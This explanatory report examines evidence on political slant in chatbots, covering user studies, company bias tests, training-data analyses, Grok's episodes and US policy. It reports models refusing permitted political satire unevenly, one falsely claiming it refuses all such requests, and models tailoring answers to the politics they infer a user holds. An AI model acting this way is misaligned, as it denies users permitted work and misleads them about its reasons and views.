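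The episode doesn't support Domingos's claim that the original ChatGPT was "more neutral". Stable Diffusion's training data led it to produce badly skewed pictures of people on social services. If text models are at all similar, a company that leaves its model alone will get one with the internet's biases rather than a neutral one.

The evidence on manipulation is mixed. Biles (2024), writing for the conservative-leaning site Mind Matters, warned that companies like Google can influence how people "think, feel, and even vote". Douthat (2024), in *Should We Fear the Woke A.I.?*, imagined a 1956 science-fiction story about computers that can answer any question, which would surely end by revealing a secret. Gemini was poorly suited to manipulation because its pictures were so absurd that users caught them almost at once. A subtler version would be more worrying. If Gemini had changed only its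 pictures of chefs and dog walkers, hardly anyone would have noticed, and most of those who did might not have minded.

Finally, Domingos wanted AI to be apolitical, but that is hard to define even in the dog walker example. Gemini could match the mix of people in its training pictures, in the user's country or in the world. Each choice would produce a different mix of faces, and someone at Google would have to pick one.

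## Do chatbots lean left, and can they be made neutral?

The Gemini pictures show little about how chatbots answer political questions in text. Domingos claimed that those answers favour the left and that a company had deliberately tuned its chatbot to produce that slant. Most studies find that chatbots' default answers do lean left, though the size of the lean depends on how researchers ask the questions. It is much harder to test whether a company intended the slant, because a chatbot can acquire one in several ways that nobody planned.

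### How Americans rate the answers

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two colleagues put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. They had 10,007 Americans compare the answers head to head, without the models' names, and collected 180,126 judgements of slant (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people thought nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies. Democrats saw one in the models of seven companies, even though they had no obvious partisan reason to complain.

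OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived left slant, four times that of Google's models, which were statistically indistinguishable from neutral a year after the image failure. Models from xAI, the company Elon Musk founded, had the second-strongest perceived left slant, although xAI advertises its commitment to unbiased output.

The study measures what people perceive, and Hall accepts that people can mistake an accurate answer for a slanted one. He also found that when the researchers simply told a model to be neutral, people saw less slant, rated the answers as better and trusted them more.

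### How the companies test themselves

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of ChatGPT using about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, worded from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. A version of GPT-5 scored the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1 based on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reports scores of 0.107 and 0.138 for two older models, and about 30% less bias for GPT-5.

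OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so this figure doesn't show how often political answers are biased. OpenAI also found that angry liberal questions made the models less objective than angry conservative ones did. The models seldom dismissed users' views and more often amplified them, so ChatGPT probably amplified angry liberals' views more than angry conservatives' views.

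Anthropic used pairs of requests, which is the kind of test that the fossil-fuel essay lacked. It asked each model to do the same task from opposing political positions, such as defending the Democrats' and then the Republicans' approach to healthcare, and checked whether both answers were equally helpful. Across 1,350 pairs, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gives these scores for even-handedness:

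| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Claude did the grading, which could have biased the results, but in a smaller check GPT-5 agreed with its verdicts on even-handedness 92% of the time. A bigger problem is that Claude had standing instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Llama's low score is also less certain than the others. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders disagreed most about Llama, partly because GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers as even-handed when one was polite but didn't do the task.

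These high scores are consistent with the Stanford study, because a chatbot can write equally good essays for both parties on request and still lean left when someone asks it what should be done.

### Why questionnaires can mislead

Most academic studies have given chatbots the same political quizzes that people take, which require agreeing or disagreeing with a series of statements. The chatbots nearly always score left of centre. But a chatbot that must agree or disagree that the government should regulate corporations more can't reply that there are good arguments on both sides, even if it normally would.

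A chatbot's answers also depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) compared six leading models' answers to Pew survey questions with those of real Democrats and Republicans. On the 500 questions that divide the parties most, the models were closer to Democrats 70–77% of the time. That share fell to 14–43% when the researchers added a sentence in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

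Törnberg and Schimmel suspect that the models treat an unidentified questioner as someone who wants a left-leaning answer. When asked to guess which answer the person wanted, the models chose the one most popular with Democrats 75% of the time. These guesses are weak evidence of what drives the models' answers, but the shift in the answers is large and appeared in all six models, which makes a fixed ideology unlikely. The default answers still matter because few people state their politics before asking a question.

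A chatbot's general opinions may also be a poor guide to how it judges a particular policy. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a questionnaire written for Swiss elections, and their answers best matched the positions of left-wing parties. He then gave nine leading models official summaries of 48 real Swiss referendums and asked for a yes or no on each. One model refused nearly every request, while the other eight gave answers that mostly matched the positions of centrist parties. On the questionnaire, those eight were 4 percentage points closer to the Social Democrats than to the centrist party Die Mitte, but on the referendums they were 22 points closer to Die Mitte.

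The referendum test also has a weakness, because the results were public and some models may have learned them in training. GPT-5.4 matched the voters' decision 98% of the time, which seems more likely to reflect memorized results than political moderation.

### Where a slant could come from

| Possible source | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| Training text | The base model already leans the same way. |
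| Raters' preferences | The lean appears or grows when the developer trains on ratings, and a different group of raters produces a different lean. |
| Written rules | The lean shifts when the developer changes only the raters' guidelines or the standing instructions. |
| Intent | Documents or witnesses show that the developer wanted the lean, or noticed it and chose to keep it. |

An early comparison fits Domingos's account best. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political tests to 24 chatbots, and most of the tests placed them left of centre. Five base models showed no such lean, which suggested that fine-tuning had produced it. But the base models gave unusable answers 42% of the time, compared with 11% for the chatbots, and incoherent answers tend to average out near the centre whatever the model has learned. Rozado called this part of his results inconclusive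 and did not treat it as evidence that companies intended the lean.

Later work found a left lean in the training text itself. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues sampled the text behind three families of open models in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025). Few of the documents were political, but left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The ratio was between 1.7 and 2.6 to one in the text used for base models. In the fine-tuning data for one of the models, OLMo 3, it was 4.5 to one at one stage and 6.3 to one at another.

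The base version of OLMo 3 already took the same side as the finished chatbot on the issues studied, so its left lean did not begin with fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data was more lopsided, however, and may have strengthened the lean. Ceron and colleagues show that models' positions closely follow those in their training text, but they did not change the text to see whether the positions changed too. They also used language models to sort the documents, which could have introduced a slant. A separate count based on news outlets showed a lean in the same direction for the three datasets it covered.

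A base model whose answers average out near the political centre may still take sides on individual issues. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave 84 unfinished sentences to the base and fine-tuned versions of a small Llama model. The base version continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", but described abortion access as "a right, not a privilege". The fine-tuned version summarised the arguments on both sides. Fine-tuning made this model's answers more balanced, the reverse of what Domingos said had happened to ChatGPT.

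Fine-tuning can also create a slant that the base model lacked. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) asked seven small open models, before and after fine-tuning, which of two countries had behaved more justifiably in invented disputes. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral on China. After fine-tuning, six of the seven models had shifted towards the country or region where their developer is based. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, changed most, going from neutral to favouring China by odds of about 18 to one. These biases are national rather than left-right, but they show that a company's fine-tuning can affect a model's slant far more than the training text does.

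Other comparisons have found that fine-tuning matters less. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), it had only a small or moderate effect on most questions and sometimes reversed the direction of the lean. How much each of the two causes contributes probably varies by model.

### Could truthfulness be the cause?

Chatbots may lean left because companies train them to be accurate, which is a more awkward possibility for critics. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested this idea on reward models, which score answers during RLHF. They trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using everyday and scientific facts with political content removed. They then used these models to score 13,855 pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements. In 11 of 12 cases,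 the left-wing statements got higher scores on average.

The pattern of the lean doesn't fit the idea that the left is right more often. The lean was much stronger on labour unions, where the disagreement is largely about values, than on climate change, where one side more often disputes the science. On taxes and the death penalty, the reward models preferred the right-wing statements. Fulay and colleagues could not identify the cause. The later finding about training text suggests one, since the reward models started from base models trained on the Pile, a left-leaning collection of text. Learning to prefer true statements might have brought out associations already in those models, though nobody has shown this.

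These experiments can't show what a company intended. Published documents are better evidence, and Anthropic's suggest that its aim wasn't partisan. The company says it has rewarded Claude for answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. That statement doesn't prove what happened in training, but critics who allege a partisan aim need some evidence for it.

### Grok and the limits of pushing back

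xAI's chatbot Grok shows how quickly a developer can change what a chatbot says, and how hard it is to get the intended result. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about other things. xAI said that someone had changed its standing instructions without authorisation. Grok's antisemitic answers came that July, and xAI apologised and removed the "politically incorrect" instruction behind them.

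Both episodes pushed Grok towards far-right themes, but neither seems to have made it consistently conservative. Later that year, Grok 4 scored 96% on Anthropic's test of even-handedness. In Barmettler's referendums, a newer version voted yes only three times out of 48 and rejected progressive and conservative proposals at almost the same rate, which Barmettler calls an aversion to change. A steadier shift is possible with fine-tuning, which is much more precise than adding a line to the standing instructions. Rozado had found that fine-tuning on a modest amount of political writing could move a model to a chosen place on the political spectrum.

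### Whom chatbots refuse to criticise

Refusals follow a different pattern from slant. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. The board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports that the models refused 14% of requests about places that allow such criticism, including the United States, Britain and Japan, and 34% of requests about places that punish it, such as China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. The researchers sent the requests from Australia, where no law against such criticism applied.

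The averages combine models with very different refusal rates. Gemini 3 Pro refused 1% of requests about the freer places and 30% of those about the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rates were 16% and 59%, while GPT-5.2's were almost equal, at 23% and 24%. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a flyer against Donald Trump all five times it was asked, but never wrote one against Xi Jinping. When it refused, it sometimes claimed that it would not write such material about any political leader, which was untrue. This is a good reason to distrust chatbots' explanations for their refusals, including ChatGPT's remark about its "programming". The same model had scored 94% on Anthropic's even-handedness test, but that test dealt mostly with American politics.

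The Board could not determine the cause, which might be training text, caution about users' safety or a deliberate restriction. It also didn't compare US politicians of different parties, so its results can't show whether chatbots protect the American left. They do show that refusals can favour governments that few Silicon Valley progressives would want to protect.

Some models also decline to take sides. Gemini 3 Flash wrote every flyer but was among the most reluctant to give a political opinion, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused nearly all of Barmettler's referendum questions.

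### The American government's remedy

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. These models must be "truth-seeking", which means giving accurate answers and acknowledging uncertainty. They must also be ideologically neutral, so developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. The order gives DEI as an example of ideological dogma.

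The government has applied the order mainly through contracts and paperwork. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to put the two conditions into their contracts and to ask sellers for documents about their models and the rules for using them. A seller that breaks the conditions and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its product.

The neutrality rule concerns what developers do intentionally, so a lean that a model learned from the web would not clearly break it. An agency would have to prove intent, which researchers have been unable to do. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall objects that the administration has not said what counts as ideological bias, how to measure it, or what would keep the policy from becoming state censorship.

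A separate December 2025 order led the FTC, the federal consumer-protection agency, to propose a policy for AI companies generally. The proposal warns that a company might secretly train a model to distort factual answers for ideological reasons, and treats this as possible consumer deception. A company could avoid liability by clearly disclosing its model's aims to users, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026). *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) calls the agency's premise speculative and contrasts it with the refusals that the Oversight Board had measured.

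### What would a neutral answer be?

To meet Domingos's demand for apolitical AI, a company would have to choose between several meanings of "apolitical". When the Stanford researchers asked whether the United States should keep the death penalty, a model from Alibaba answered no, on the grounds that executions leave no room for a second chance. The answer didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and people judged it to be left-leaning.

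One way to be neutral is to treat both sides equally. When the researchers told a Google model to be neutral, its answer on the death penalty included strong arguments for and against, along with the fact that the states remain divided. That approach works well for the death penalty, but people don't want it for every question. A company would have to decide which questions are open and which positions deserve to be included.

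Another approach is to match public opinion. Polls have found that a small majority of Americans support the death penalty for murder, so the chatbot would support it too. Opponents would call that a slant to the right, and the answer would have to change if majority opinion did.

A chatbot could also stick to the facts. Facts can't settle whether the state should execute murderers, but they affect how strong the arguments are. Courts have sentenced innocent people to death, and researchers have not established whether executions deter murder. Reporting both points strengthens a leading argument against the death penalty and weakens one in favour. Some readers would see that as bias, but giving the two arguments equal weight would misrepresent the evidence.

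The conflict is sharper when a chatbot has to judge a government's record. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) had five chatbot set-ups rate the long-term effects of 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5. He told them to rely on evidence rather than politics, and repeated the exercise twice a day for a month in autumn 2026. The average rating was +2.65 for Obama's actions, +2.04 for Biden's, −0.67 for Trump's in his first term and −2.95 for Trump's in his second.

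The close agreement among the set-ups doesn't show that their ratings are right, and there is no agreed set of correct scores to check them against. Three of the five were versions of Claude, and Claude Opus 5, the model behind two of those, also helped choose the actions. All five may have learned from similar text. If the ratings are accurate, a company that forced the presidents' scores to be equal would make its chatbot less truthful. But telling the chatbot to stick to the facts wouldn't remove the slant if the ratings reflect a slant in the training text.
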